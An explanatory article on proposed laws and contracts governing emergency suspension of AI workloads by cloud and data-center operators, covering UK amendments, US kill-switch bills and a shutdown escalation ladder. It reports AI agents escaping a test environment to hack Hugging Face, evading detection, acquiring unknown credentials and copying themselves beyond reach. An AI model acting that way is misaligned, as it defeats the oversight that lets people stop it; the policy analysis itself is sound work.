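# Emergency suspension of AI computing: proposed legal duties and protections for cloud and data-center operators

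## Compute providers, suspension and the legal risk of acting first

Emergency suspension of AI computing means temporarily halting the computers that run a dangerous AI system. The company able to do this is often a compute provider, which supplies computing capacity to others, either as a cloud service or as space and power for customers' own machines. Proposed laws on suspension mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the time. Developers train and run these models on tens of thousands of specialized chips, and many rent the chips. The worst case that motivates these proposals is a loss of control, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system, with potentially catastrophic results. If the developer cannot or will not shut such a system down, the company that rents out the machines may still be able to.

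A suspension can apply to one workload (a computing job, such as training a model or running it for users) or to everything in a customer's account. Unlike termination, which ends the service permanently, a suspension can in principle be reversed.

On July 23, 2026, two members of the US House introduced a bill that would require developers of certain powerful AI systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*. The Department of Homeland Security could order developers to do so in some circumstances. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that some of its models had escaped a controlled environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

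### Who supplies the computing

The largest suppliers are general-purpose cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, which the industry calls hyperscalers. Their customers rent capacity over the internet and have no physical access to the hardware. The cloud company's software assigns the machines, meters their use and can take them back.

Specialist GPU clouds, of which CoreWeave is a prominent example, do something similar, mainly with graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. Some of CoreWeave's business is "bare metal", meaning the customer gets whole physical machines and installs its own software. Its *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, which it filed with the US securities regulator in 2025, is a bare-metal contract. A bare-metal provider can still switch a machine off, but it sees less of what the machine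 is doing.

A colocation operator supplies floor space, electricity, cooling, guards and a place to plug in network cables. The customer brings the machines and runs them. The operator knows how much power a customer draws and who may enter, but it normally has no login to the customer's machines.

Some AI developers own their data centers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argued that compute providers should serve as intermediaries between AI companies and regulators, much as banks do in policing money laundering. It counted companies that mainly supply themselves, such as Meta, as compute providers too, so that a developer could not escape the rules by labeling its usage internal. Including these companies seems right, but it changes the problem, because when developer and provider are one company, there is no contract to breach and no outsider who can independently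 suspend the computing.

A single AI job can depend on more than one of these businesses. The CoreWeave–OpenAI agreement mentions facilities that belong to CoreWeave's subcontractors, so an OpenAI job may run on CoreWeave's machines inside a third company's building. Two firms besides the developer could then stop the job, each using different tools and bound by different contracts.

### From one job to a whole building

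The mildest intervention is throttling, which slows a job without ending it. Heim and colleagues also describe reducing the resources available to a customer, turning off the workload of concern, and shutting the customer out completely. More severe measures target the hardware and the building.

| Step | What it stops | Cloud company | Colocation operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle a job | Part of one workload's speed | Yes | No |
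| Stop a job | One workload | Yes, if it can tell which one | No |
| Suspend an account | Everything the customer runs there | Yes | No; it can only keep the customer's staff out of the building |
| Cut network links | Contact with the outside, while the machines keep computing | Yes | Yes, for links it controls |
| Switch off machines | Everything running on them | Yes, remotely | Yes, by cutting their power |
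| Close the facility | Every customer in the building | Only where it runs the building | Yes |

The options in the colocation column are limited because the tenant owns the machines. The operator has no login, so it cannot single out a job and in practice can only disconnect the network or cut the power. How precise this is depends on the tenant. If one developer fills a hall with a single training cluster, cutting the hall's power is fairly precise. If the tenant is a cloud company with a thousand customers, it interrupts service to all of them.

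Cloud companies have more precise tools, though less precise than the table might suggest. "Account" can mean several things, and Google's support pages describe four levels of suspension. Suspending a project, a container for related workloads, shuts down everything in it. Suspending a billing account stops every resource attached to it, possibly across many projects. Suspending a person's Google Cloud account locks that person out of the cloud but not out of Gmail, while disabling their Google-wide account cuts off Gmail and other Google services too. These last two measures act on people, and a disabled owner's workloads keep running if the project has another active owner. A suspension order would therefore have to specify whether it requires locking out a user or stopping a computation.

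A provider also has to know what to stop. Heim and colleagues rated account-level enforcement "highly feasible" and noted that providers already use it widely. They rated model-level enforcement (withdrawing service because a particular model is running or behaving dangerously) as impossible at the time unless the provider looked directly at the customer's code or data, though they thought technical work might change this. They expected providers to be able to recognize very large training or deployment jobs from ordinary usage records, but those records alone probably cannot show that a model has stopped obeying its developer.

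Suspensions also can't always be fully reversed. Google marks a project for deletion after nine months of suspension and fully deletes it roughly 30 days later. After a billing suspension, the customer may have to restart services manually. A law on temporary suspension would need to override defaults like these, or a customer could permanently lose a project during a long investigation.

### What the contracts allow

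With no special statute in force, a provider's power to suspend service comes mainly from its contract with the customer. The relevant parts are the acceptable-use policy, which lists forbidden uses, and the suspension clause, which sets out when and how quickly the provider may cut service.

AWS's standard customer agreement (AWS, 2026) allows it to suspend service "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that a customer's use "poses a security risk to the Services or any third party". The inclusion of third parties matters because the likely victim of a runaway AI system is neither AWS nor its customer. AWS may also suspend service if the use could expose it, or anyone else, to liability. It may terminate service immediately to comply with "requests of governmental entities", which need not be binding orders, but the suspension clause has no matching ground. Under these terms,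 a provider facing an informal government request has a clearer right to terminate service permanently than to suspend it reversibly.

Google (2025) worded its clause differently in the October 2025 version of its cloud terms, which it has since revised. When a customer violates the acceptable-use policy, Google asks for a correction and may suspend if the customer hasn't made one within 24 hours. It may suspend immediately if it reasonably believes this is "needed to protect the Services, Google's infrastructure supporting the Services or any other customer", a list that doesn't include outsiders. But Google may also suspend immediately when a customer breaches the section on restrictions, which forbids using the services in violation of the acceptable-use policy. That policy bars customers from using the services to violate the legal rights of others, and Google applies it to customers'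 use of AI agents. An agent breaking into a stranger's servers would therefore seem to justify immediate suspension. A customer could reply that the 24-hour rule means nothing if every policy violation also allows immediate suspension, and that a system acting against its developer's wishes is not the developer's "use". Neither argument looks especially strong, but a provider's lawyer would have to consider both during an emergency.

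OpenAI got much tighter terms from CoreWeave. Their agreement bars CoreWeave from suspending service "at any time for any reason", with a short list of exceptions. CoreWeave may suspend service to obey a law-enforcement order, subpoena or injunction that "expressly requires" it, or a legally binding demand from a regulator with authority over CoreWeave. It may also do so for outages the two companies have agreed on and for force majeure, which broadly means events beyond a party's control. The clause also refers to suspensions that OpenAI requests and to a section on payment. CoreWeave must notify OpenAI immediately where the law allows, help it challenge a law-enforcement or court order if OpenAI wishes, and use best efforts to restore service. The clause does not list danger to third parties or a breach of the acceptable-use policy as grounds for suspension, although CoreWeave's *Acceptable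 Use Policy* (2021) reserves a right to "remedial action" against customers on its standard terms.

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, also filed in 2025, shows that specialist clouds do not always write narrow suspension clauses. It lets CoreWeave limit or suspend service in its "sole discretion" and "without incurring obligation or liability", for emergency maintenance, for the security of its own or its suppliers' systems, or because of a government demand that requires it. CoreWeave therefore has very different powers over two frontier developers. The difference presumably comes from bargaining, and certainly not from any judgment about whose models are more dangerous.

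Suppose that at two in the morning a provider sees attack traffic going from a developer's cluster to an unrelated company. Nobody at the developer answers the phone, and no agency has issued an order. AWS's standard terms let the provider suspend service as soon as it sends notice, and Google's very likely let it suspend too. Meta's terms with CoreWeave allow suspension if the provider has grounds to think its own network or a supplier's is at risk. Under OpenAI's terms, the provider would have to justify suspension under the force majeure clause or wait for someone with legal authority to act.

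### The price of acting and the price of waiting

A provider that suspends service without a contractual right to do so breaches the contract. The usual remedy is damages, which is money to put the customer where it would have been had the service continued. For an interrupted training run, this could include the cost of replacement capacity and lost work. The provider might plead necessity or public policy, but only afterwards, in court, and without a statute designed for such cases.

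The provider's exposure also depends on the contract. AWS excludes liability for lost profits and for unavailability of the service, and caps any remaining liability at the fees paid over the previous 12 months. Google likewise excludes lost revenue and profits and uses a 12-month cap, with exceptions such as fraud. An AWS customer may also owe fees for the period of suspension. Mistakenly suspending an ordinary customer on standard terms therefore carries modest legal risk for the provider. The same can't be assumed for frontier developers, whose systems cause the most worry and who are best able to negotiate limits on the provider's freedom to suspend them. Google notes that customers who have signed an offline version of its agreement are bound by that version instead, and the CoreWeave–OpenAI contract shows the kind of terms a large buyer can obtain.

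Waiting carries less legal risk than acting first. In common-law countries such as the United States and England, a person generally has no duty to rescue strangers from a danger that somebody else created. Exceptions include cases where the person has a special relationship with the victim or the attacker, or helped to create the danger. A victim could argue that a provider which kept supplying computing power after a clear warning was contributing to the harm rather than merely standing by. That argument has some force, and it gets stronger as the warnings get clearer, but a victim couldn't count on it succeeding against a compute provider. Contracts can further reduce the provider's risk. AWS customers, for example, agree to cover AWS's losses from third-party claims about their use of the service.

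The legal incentives favor waiting for an order, especially where the contract most restricts the provider's right to suspend service. Providers still have other reasons to act first. They have reputations and networks to protect, and their employees would not want to watch a disaster unfold.

Developers and compute providers could in theory fix this by agreeing on an emergency clause in their contracts. Monique Bhargava, a technology lawyer at Reed Smith, told TechTarget that some companies already ask AI vendors for something like a kill switch, but those buyers want to protect themselves from a vendor's product. The main argument for legislation is that a runaway system might hurt people outside the contract, and neither the developer nor the provider has much reason to pay for those people's safety.

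### Suspension duty, capability duty and safe harbor

A suspension duty is a legal obligation to suspend computing, either on an order or when stated conditions arise. For example, a statute might require a cloud company to halt a named account within one hour of an order from a designated agency. The duty is meant for providers that could stop a dangerous workload but prefer not to, perhaps because the customer brings in a large part of their revenue. The agency in this example is the triggering authority, the body whose decision makes the suspension lawful or compulsory. The evidentiary threshold is the proof the agency needs before it may issue the order.

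A provider that is willing to suspend computing can still fail to do so, perhaps because nobody has ever tried to stop a cluster of that size quickly or because the only engineer with the right permissions is unreachable. Lawmakers can address this with a capability duty, which requires providers to stay able to suspend whether or not an order ever comes. For example, they could require every large provider to rehearse shutting down its biggest customer's machines twice a year and report how long it took.

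A safe harbor protects a party from liability if it meets stated conditions. Under a simple version, a provider that suspends service on reasonable evidence and informs the customer and an agency within a day would owe no damages, even if the alarm proved false. This would help when a provider wants to act but its lawyers advise against it. The protection matters most before any order arrives, since even the CoreWeave–OpenAI contract lets the provider obey a binding order. A safe harbor doesn't require anyone to act, so it wouldn't change the behavior of a provider that is content to wait.

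False alarms complicate all of these rules because a suspension can comply with the law and still prove unnecessary. For example, the attack traffic might turn out to be a security test that the target company had agreed to. The provider had good evidence and followed every step the statute required, but the customer lost a night's computing needlessly. A legislature has to decide whether the provider's immunity and the customer's compensation should depend on whether the suspension met the legal requirements or on whether it proved necessary. It can choose a different test for each.

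A suspension law also has to account for its effect on ordinary customers. If a provider faces heavy penalties for failing to suspend and none for suspending by mistake, its safest policy is to halt any workload that looks unusual. The result is over-suspension, the halting of lawful and harmless workloads. A provider might halt a university's climate simulation, for example, because it is unusually large.

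## Bills and model laws: who would have to suspend what

Some lawmakers would place the duty to halt a dangerous AI system on the company that runs the data center, and others on the company that offers the system to users. The choice matters most when a developer has lost control of its system or refuses to act, because a duty that binds only the developer is then of little use. None of the shutdown duties described below was in force in late 2026.

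### The UK proposal for data centers

The most direct attempt to bind data-center operators is a clause that Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed in 2026 for a UK government bill that extends cybersecurity rules to more companies. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would allow regulations to give the Secretary of State, a senior government minister, "last-resort powers". In an AI emergency, the minister could direct the shutdown of a data center or of AI systems deployed from one.

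The clause allows the government to make these regulations but does not require it to. Any such regulations would have to oblige operators of data centers that train, deploy or run AI to suspend operations in an emergency and to prepare for doing so. Operators would need equipment that makes a shutdown possible and a secure channel on which the minister can reach them, and they would have to hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they could reopen only once they had reported the incident and taken steps to prevent another.

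The exercises may be the most useful part, since organizations often have shutdown plans that nobody has tried. Kiteworks, a software company, surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79% of organizations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, compared with the 60% it had forecast, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*. Those organizations use AI agents and mostly don't run data centers, so the figure is weak evidence of how well a large cloud company would perform. It does suggest that a rule requiring a shutdown capability should also require testing.

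An operator that failed to meet the requirements would commit a criminal offence, though Sobel's text set no sentence. The offence covers preparatory requirements, such as equipment and exercises, but doesn't expressly cover disobeying a shutdown direction. The regulations could also let the minister close premises or switch systems off directly, but only on a reasonable belief that somebody has committed the offence, is committing it or may be about to. An operator that had met the preparatory requirements could therefore refuse an order and argue that it had committed no offence. The regulations could fix this by adding an explicit duty to obey, which the clause's open-ended list of requirements seems to allow.

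The clause uses the wider bill's definition of a data center. According to explanatory notes from UK Parliament, the bill regulates operators whose UK data-center services have a capacity of 1 megawatt or more. One megawatt can power several hundred of the chips used to train frontier models, far fewer than a frontier training cluster contains. The clause doesn't specify whether its own duties start at 1 megawatt, so regulations would need to settle that.

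Eleven other MPs, from Labour, the Conservatives, Plaid Cymru and the independents, signed the clause. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, supported it, but the government did not, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, argued that the UK isn't truly sovereign over AI if it cannot stop a threat on its own soil. When the Commons debated the clause on June 16, Sobel told MPs that having data centers in the UK allows the government to regulate them (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026).

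The Commons evidently passed the bill without the clause, because Lord Clement-Jones, Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding then proposed it again in the House of Lords. Their version appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), dated August 26. The new version also binds "AI providers", meaning anyone who deploys AI systems to a substantial number of people in the UK or to operators of essential services. It sets a penalty of up to two years in prison, a fine, or both.

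The Lords version closes a gap in Sobel's. His definition of an emergency required an AI system that was already available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services, so a model still in its developer's laboratory would not have qualified, however much damage it did. The Lords version also includes any AI system "operating from data centres", which would cover an unreleased model that escapes during testing.

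The redraft also introduced a mistake. The peers inserted a subsection on sentencing, which shifted the numbering, so the provisions on written notice and applications to the High Court now refer to the wrong subsections. Parliament could easily correct this, but the current wording makes the operator's main protections unclear.

Even the wider version may miss an important kind of compute provider. Suppose a specialist GPU cloud rents a hall from a colocation company, fills it with its own servers and leases entire machines to a developer. The colocation company operates the data center and the developer deploys the AI. The GPU cloud arguably does neither, even though it can switch the machines off remotely. The minister could still order the colocation company to cut the power, but that would stop the workload far more abruptly.

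Clement-Jones proposed another clause that would give suspension powers to the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The institute could set safety standards for certain frontier systems and inspect those systems. If a system failed to meet the standards, the institute could require its "provider or operator" to suspend or restrict it. These powers would apply only where the system's capabilities posed a material risk to the computer systems behind essential activities. The clause leaves enforcement and the definition of a frontier system to regulations. It doesn't define "operator", so it is unclear whether the term would cover a cloud company that runs another firm's model.

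A further amendment, from Kidron, Clement-Jones and Harding, would require companies to demonstrate, before releasing certain AI products, that the products cannot evade human oversight or shutdown, among other "red lines". The AI Security Institute would have to approve each product. This amounts to a licensing rule, and it would help little if a product passed the assessment and misbehaved later.

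### The British government's answer

The UK government rejected the shutdown power on September 11, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026). A spokesperson said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking access to models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. Officials said the government was considering further targeted measures.

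The objection is correct about a model running on servers in Virginia, but it is much weaker against the clause the peers proposed, which would let a minister stop machines in Britain. If a dangerous system were running on those machines, stopping them could help even if copies survived abroad. How much it would help depends on where the other copies are and how quickly they could take over. *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports a related complaint, that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology. A UK switch can do little about foreign machines that British services depend on.

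On October 19 the government put forward its own amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that it is meant to help the government understand how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent repeats. Detailed rules and a consultation with industry would follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the amendment as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. Such powers might supply the evidence for a suspension, but ordering someone to turn off a company's computers is a separate power.

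The peers' clause therefore lacks government support, which most amendments need to survive. The Grand Committee, where the peers proposed it, can change a bill only if nobody present objects, so the sponsors would normally have to bring the clause back at a later stage to force a vote. Sobel planned a separate AI Security Bill with a much more ambitious goal than stopping a machine in an emergency. It would "effectively halt the development of superintelligent AI", according to the BBC, as quoted in TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

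### California's computing clusters and two model texts

California's legislature came closest to binding compute providers. In 2024 it passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that mostly regulated frontier developers but had a separate section for anyone operating a large "computing cluster". A cluster counted if fast networking joined its machines and it could in theory perform at least 10^20 calculations per second. That takes roughly 25,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, depending on the numerical precision used.

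The duties began when a customer used enough computing to train a model of the size the bill covered. The operator had to identify the customer, ask about its purpose, keep records, and be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of the resources the customer was using to train or operate its models. That section didn't require the operator to use this ability, and it didn't specify when the operator should do so or who could order it to. It also gave the operator no protection if it acted on its own judgment.

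Operators faced penalties of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, capped at $10 million for related violations. The lower figures could be a minor expense for a large cloud company. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because its rules depended on a model's size and cost instead of the risk of its use. Wiener's later bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, dropped the section on clusters.

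Advocacy groups also published broader proposals in 2024. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group, drafted a model federal bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have created an agency to license advanced AI, with emergency powers to stop dangerous AI work. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* is a plan for preventing the development of superintelligence, which it defines broadly as AI that surpasses humans. It proposed licensing operators of large computing clusters as well as developers, and ensuring that authorities could have dangerous systems shut down.

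Both plans make emergency shutdown one part of a licensing system. An agency that already licenses a cluster knows who owns it, what it is for and whom to call, so it doesn't have to find this out during an emergency. But a legislature that might accept a narrow emergency power could easily balk at licensing the whole frontier AI industry, and no legislature has adopted either plan.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

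The most prominent US proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), targets companies that offer AI systems. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9917. The text Lieu published, dated ten days before the bill's introduction, defines its scope with two dollar amounts.

An AI system is "covered technology" if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at prevailing US cloud prices. A company is a "covered entity" if it meets three conditions together:

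- it operates such a system, or another system that incorporates one;
- it makes the technology available to third parties through a programmatic interface, a hosted service or something similar;
- it and its affiliates earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The bill exempts companies that offer the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

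The bill uses market prices, so a developer can't escape the $100 million test by owning its chips. But cloud prices fall, and the bill doesn't specify whether to use prices from the time of training or current prices. If current prices apply, a model could drop out of coverage without becoming any less dangerous. The revenue test leaves a larger gap, because a well-funded laboratory could train an extremely capable model, sell nothing and have no duties under the bill. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and then every year, and its updates could close these gaps or create new ones.

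DHS would also write the rules that create the capability duty. Each covered entity would have to be able to stop inference (running a trained model to produce output); cut off users; suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use; and shut the whole system down. The list doesn't mention training. A full shutdown might include it, but a model still in training has arguably not been "developed" yet.

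The bill also directs DHS to consider requiring milder steps that a company could take on evidence of a credible risk. These include slowing the model down, reducing the computing allocated to it, disabling one capability, and moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version. DHS would have to weigh the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure.

After a serious incident, DHS could order the company to take proportionate action, including any of the four shutdown steps. The company would then have to preserve monitoring data and the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It would have to notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied.

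The bill sets penalties of up to $2 million a day for breaking its rules and up to $20 million a day for breaking its emergency provisions. A company earning $500 million a year from the technology takes in about $1.4 million a day, so even the lower maximum exceeds its daily revenue from it. For a developer earning $50 billion a year, the higher maximum is about 15% of daily revenue. That is a substantial penalty, but a company convinced that the order was a mistake might pay it for a day or two. The bill excuses trivial violations and technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them.

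The bill contains no immunity or compensation clause. It gives a company no express protection from its customers' lawsuits, whether the company suspends service under an order or earlier, on its own evidence. If DHS orders a shutdown that proves unnecessary, the bill lets the company challenge the order but provides no payment for its losses. The UK clause does mention compensation, which the High Court could order.

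On November 26 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, between the election and the start of the next Congress on January 3, 2027. If Congress doesn't pass it by then, the bill lapses and someone must reintroduce it. Lieu would be well placed to do so, since House Democrats elected him to their fourth-ranking post in November and will hold the majority from January.

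Broadband Breakfast also questioned whether the bill would have covered the Hugging Face breach that preceded it. The agents involved were running in one of OpenAI's own tests, using a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill excludes incidents that occur in structured testing and, according to Broadband Breakfast, covers only systems offered to third parties.

That second point is less certain because the requirement to offer the technology to third parties appears in the definition of the company but not in the definition of the system. OpenAI would probably qualify because of the products it sells, and DHS could then argue that an unreleased model is also "a covered technology of such covered entity". The exclusion for testing is a more serious obstacle to DHS than the third-party requirement.

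### Would a cloud company be a "covered entity"?

H.R. 9917's definition of a covered entity does not require the entity to have developed the AI system. A cloud company could therefore be covered because of a model someone else developed, depending on what the company sells.

A provider that only rents out machines, as CoreWeave does for OpenAI, is almost certainly outside the bill. CoreWeave operates the hardware, but OpenAI operates the model and offers it to users. The provider's income comes from renting machines, which is hard to describe as revenue "from" an AI system. The bill's definition of an AI system includes "hardware", but only hardware that operates autonomously by using AI, such as a robot. An ordinary server doesn't become an AI system because a customer runs a model on it. A colocation operator is even less likely to be covered.

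The answer changes when a cloud company sells access to another firm's model through its own service, as Amazon does with Bedrock. If the company runs the model on its own servers, offers it through an API and charges for each use, it plausibly meets the first two conditions. The outcome then depends on the $500 million test.

That revenue test is hard to apply when a cloud company resells another developer's model. If a customer pays the cloud company $100 and $80 of it goes to the developer, the cloud company's gross revenue could be $100 or $20, depending on which firm is legally the seller. The bill also doesn't make clear whether the $500 million must come from one model or can be the total from several. It refers to "a covered technology" in the singular, but in US statutes the singular includes the plural unless the context shows otherwise. A company reselling several frontier models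 would want DHS to answer both questions before it built anything.

Some cloud companies, such as Google, would qualify because they also make frontier models. Google's duties would apply to the covered technology "of such covered entity", which most naturally means its own models. The bill would therefore be a weak basis for requiring Google to stop a customer's model merely because the customer rents Google's machines. Owning a minority stake in the model's developer wouldn't normally change this, because the bill counts companies as affiliates only if one controls the other or a third party controls both.

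DHS could therefore order OpenAI to stop a model but would have no express power to give CoreWeave the same order. This would matter little if OpenAI still controlled the model, because OpenAI could stop it or ask CoreWeave to suspend the machines. If OpenAI couldn't or wouldn't act, CoreWeave would need another ground for suspension under their contract, and an order addressed to OpenAI doesn't obviously count as one that "expressly requires" CoreWeave to suspend.

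DHS could reduce the problem with a rule requiring developers that rent computing to have contracts under which the provider will stop the machines on request, and to test the arrangement. The bill's reference to altering a model's "compute allocation" gives some support for such a rule. The rule would reach providers through their customers, but a shutdown would still depend on the customer requesting it or having agreed in advance that someone else could.

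### A switch that stays with the company

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, has proposed a simpler bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require any advanced AI model sold in the United States to have a kill switch. Anews reported that the company, not the federal government, would decide when to use it. This avoids the fear that officials might shut down a lawful business for political reasons, and the switch would help a developer that wants to shut down its model but has no reliable way to do so. However, the bill would only require developers to have the switch, so a developer that preferred to keep its model running could do so.

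On September 16 Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any senator can block. Senator Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. He argued that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing a broad mandate that could affect search engines and medical software, and he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into their tools for analyzing prescriptions. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy refused, saying another study could cause more delay.

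Paul's objection is stronger against an open-ended mandate than against one with high thresholds. Under H.R. 9917, the maker of a prescription tool would have duties only if the tool used a model that cost more than $100 million to train and brought in at least $500 million a year. But the bill also covers systems that "incorporate" a frontier model, so a very successful medical product could qualify. Its maker might then need a plan for shutting it down without leaving hospitals stranded. Gary Barlet, an executive at the security company Illumio, similarly told ITPro that a shutdown triggered too aggressively could harm businesses economically if they depend on the model.

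Representative Tom Kean Jr., a Republican, introduced a House bill with the same name on September 24. A bipartisan Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced nine days earlier, would have the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards and guidelines for controlling AI agents. Such standards could help providers and developers agree on what counts as a working shutdown, but they would not by themselves require anyone to carry one out.

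The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is a broader oversight bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Broadband Breakfast described its main subjects as risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, and mentioned no power to suspend a system. The bill could still matter for suspension because, as introduced, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in those three areas.

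A state law requiring cloud companies to maintain a shutdown capability would probably fall outside that bar, since it concerns a different subject and binds different companies. A developer could argue otherwise if the state law relied heavily on incident reports. On November 19, Trahan released an outline that would instead preserve state laws offering more protection than the federal law, but a week later the sponsors had not published a revised bill.

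### Compute providers as enforcers

Heim and colleagues made the fullest case for involving compute providers. They proposed four roles for providers: securing AI systems against theft and attack, keeping records, verifying what customers do and, "in some cases", enforcing rules. Enforcement could mean cutting off a developer that lacks a license, refusing to run an unlicensed model, or disabling a system that behaves uncontrollably, for example by spreading like a computer worm. Only the last is an emergency suspension. The first two depend on a licensing regime that the United States doesn't have.

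The argument for regulating AI through computing providers rests largely on their place in the supply chain. Relatively few companies can supply enough chips in one place to train a frontier model, and each usually serves several AI developers, so a regulator can reach much of the industry through a few firms. A provider can also withdraw computing from one customer without affecting others, which a government cannot do with chips it has already allowed a company to buy and take possession of. Governments already enforce some rules through private companies. Airlines, for instance, must check passengers' identities and refuse boarding in specified cases.

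Providers might be poor enforcers even if they have the technical power to suspend customers. They may hesitate to cut off a large customer, and those that sell their own models could gain from suspending a rival. Heim and colleagues acknowledged concerns about competition but expected the effect to be small, because their rules would apply only to providers and customers handling very large AI workloads. That limit is more reassuring for record keeping, which places little burden on each customer, than for suspension, where one bad decision against one developer could do a great deal of damage.

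Heim and colleagues thought their scheme would succeed only if many countries adopted it, since developers could otherwise move their work to countries with looser oversight. The risk of relocation matters somewhat less for an emergency power than for routine regulation, because a developer can spend months planning a move to avoid paperwork but can't relocate a training cluster in the hour after an incident. Moving a copy of the model may be much easier, though.

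Legislators have taken up only parts of the idea. SB 1047 would have required cluster operators to identify customers and be able to shut them down, but it didn't specify when they must do so. The UK clause would require data-center operators to stop when a minister orders them to. H.R. 9917 leaves out companies that only rent computing.

Heim and colleagues described an enforcer with more initiative than any of these. In their scheme, the provider itself identifies a violation and then takes steps fixed in advance, such as reporting the customer or restricting its access. A provider that sees attack traffic at two in the morning and can't reach the developer is in a similar position. The UK clause, SB 1047's cluster section and H.R. 9917 all lack a safe harbor for a provider that acts in that situation before an order arrives.

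### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who would be bound | What they would have to do | Maximum penalty | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK last-resort clause, Commons version | Operators of data centers used for AI | Install shutdown equipment, hold exercises and shut down when directed | Criminal offence, with no sentence set | Absent from the bill that went to the Lords |
| UK last-resort clause, Lords version | The same operators, and companies deploying AI at scale | The same | Two years in prison, a fine or both | Government rejected the power on September 11 |
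| UK AI Security Institute clause | Providers and operators of certain frontier systems | Suspend or restrict a system that fails safety standards, when required | Left to regulations | Proposed in the Lords by August 26 |
| California SB 1047, cluster section | Operators of very large computing clusters | Identify customers and be able to shut down their resources promptly | $50,000, then $100,000; $10 million for related violations | Vetoed in September 2024 |
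| Center for AI Policy model bill | Companies doing advanced AI work | Obtain licenses and obey emergency measures | No binding force | Model text from 2024 |
| ControlAI, *A Narrow Path* | Developers and operators of large clusters | Obtain licenses and allow emergency shutdown | No binding force | Policy plan from 2024 |
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | Companies offering very costly AI systems with at least $500 million in revenue from them | Be able to stop, restrict or shut down the system, and do so when ordered | $2 million a day; $20 million a day under the emergency provisions | In House committee on November 26 |
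| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy) | Companies selling advanced AI models | Install a kill switch, which the company controls | No figure reported | Paul blocked fast-track passage on September 16 |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | National Institute of Standards and Technology | Develop standards for controlling AI agents | No figure reported | Introduced on September 15 |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | AI developers | Meet transparency, audit and reporting rules; no suspension duty reported | No figure reported | Introduced; sponsors were reworking its effect on state laws in November |

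## What a provider's suspension can and cannot stop

A suspension works if somebody knows which machines a dangerous system is using and can stop them before the system is running somewhere else. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) examined whether US authorities could do this by cutting off a data center's electricity. They thought a power shutdown would be most useful when a moderately dangerous system is running on identifiable hardware and its developer can't turn it off. In milder cases the developer can stop the system, and in a civilizational emergency officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles.

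Colgan and colleagues left out deliberate misuse and ordinary malfunctions because officials can order the system's owner to act. But a malicious owner could ignore the order, so a provider's power to suspend would also help in some of those cases.

### The escalation ladder

The white paper arranges the possible responses in six steps. Cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise and most costly.

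| Step | Action | Who would take it | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system's activity | Developer, or the company deploying the system | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect it from networks and revoke its credentials (passwords and access keys) | Developer, cloud provider | It holds credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
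| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are already running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data-center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, colocation operator | Many private companies have to act, one missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
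| 6 | Disconnect the site from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computing outside US jurisdiction |

Colgan and colleagues saw signs that the first two steps are already unreliable. AI agents in testing may be able to avoid detection, and some have obtained and used credentials their operators didn't know about.

Compute providers appear at steps 2, 4 and 5 of the ladder. There is no separate step between 3 and 4 for a cloud company that stops only one customer's machines. This omission is important because a cloud company will be much more willing to stop one customer than to shut down an entire data center.

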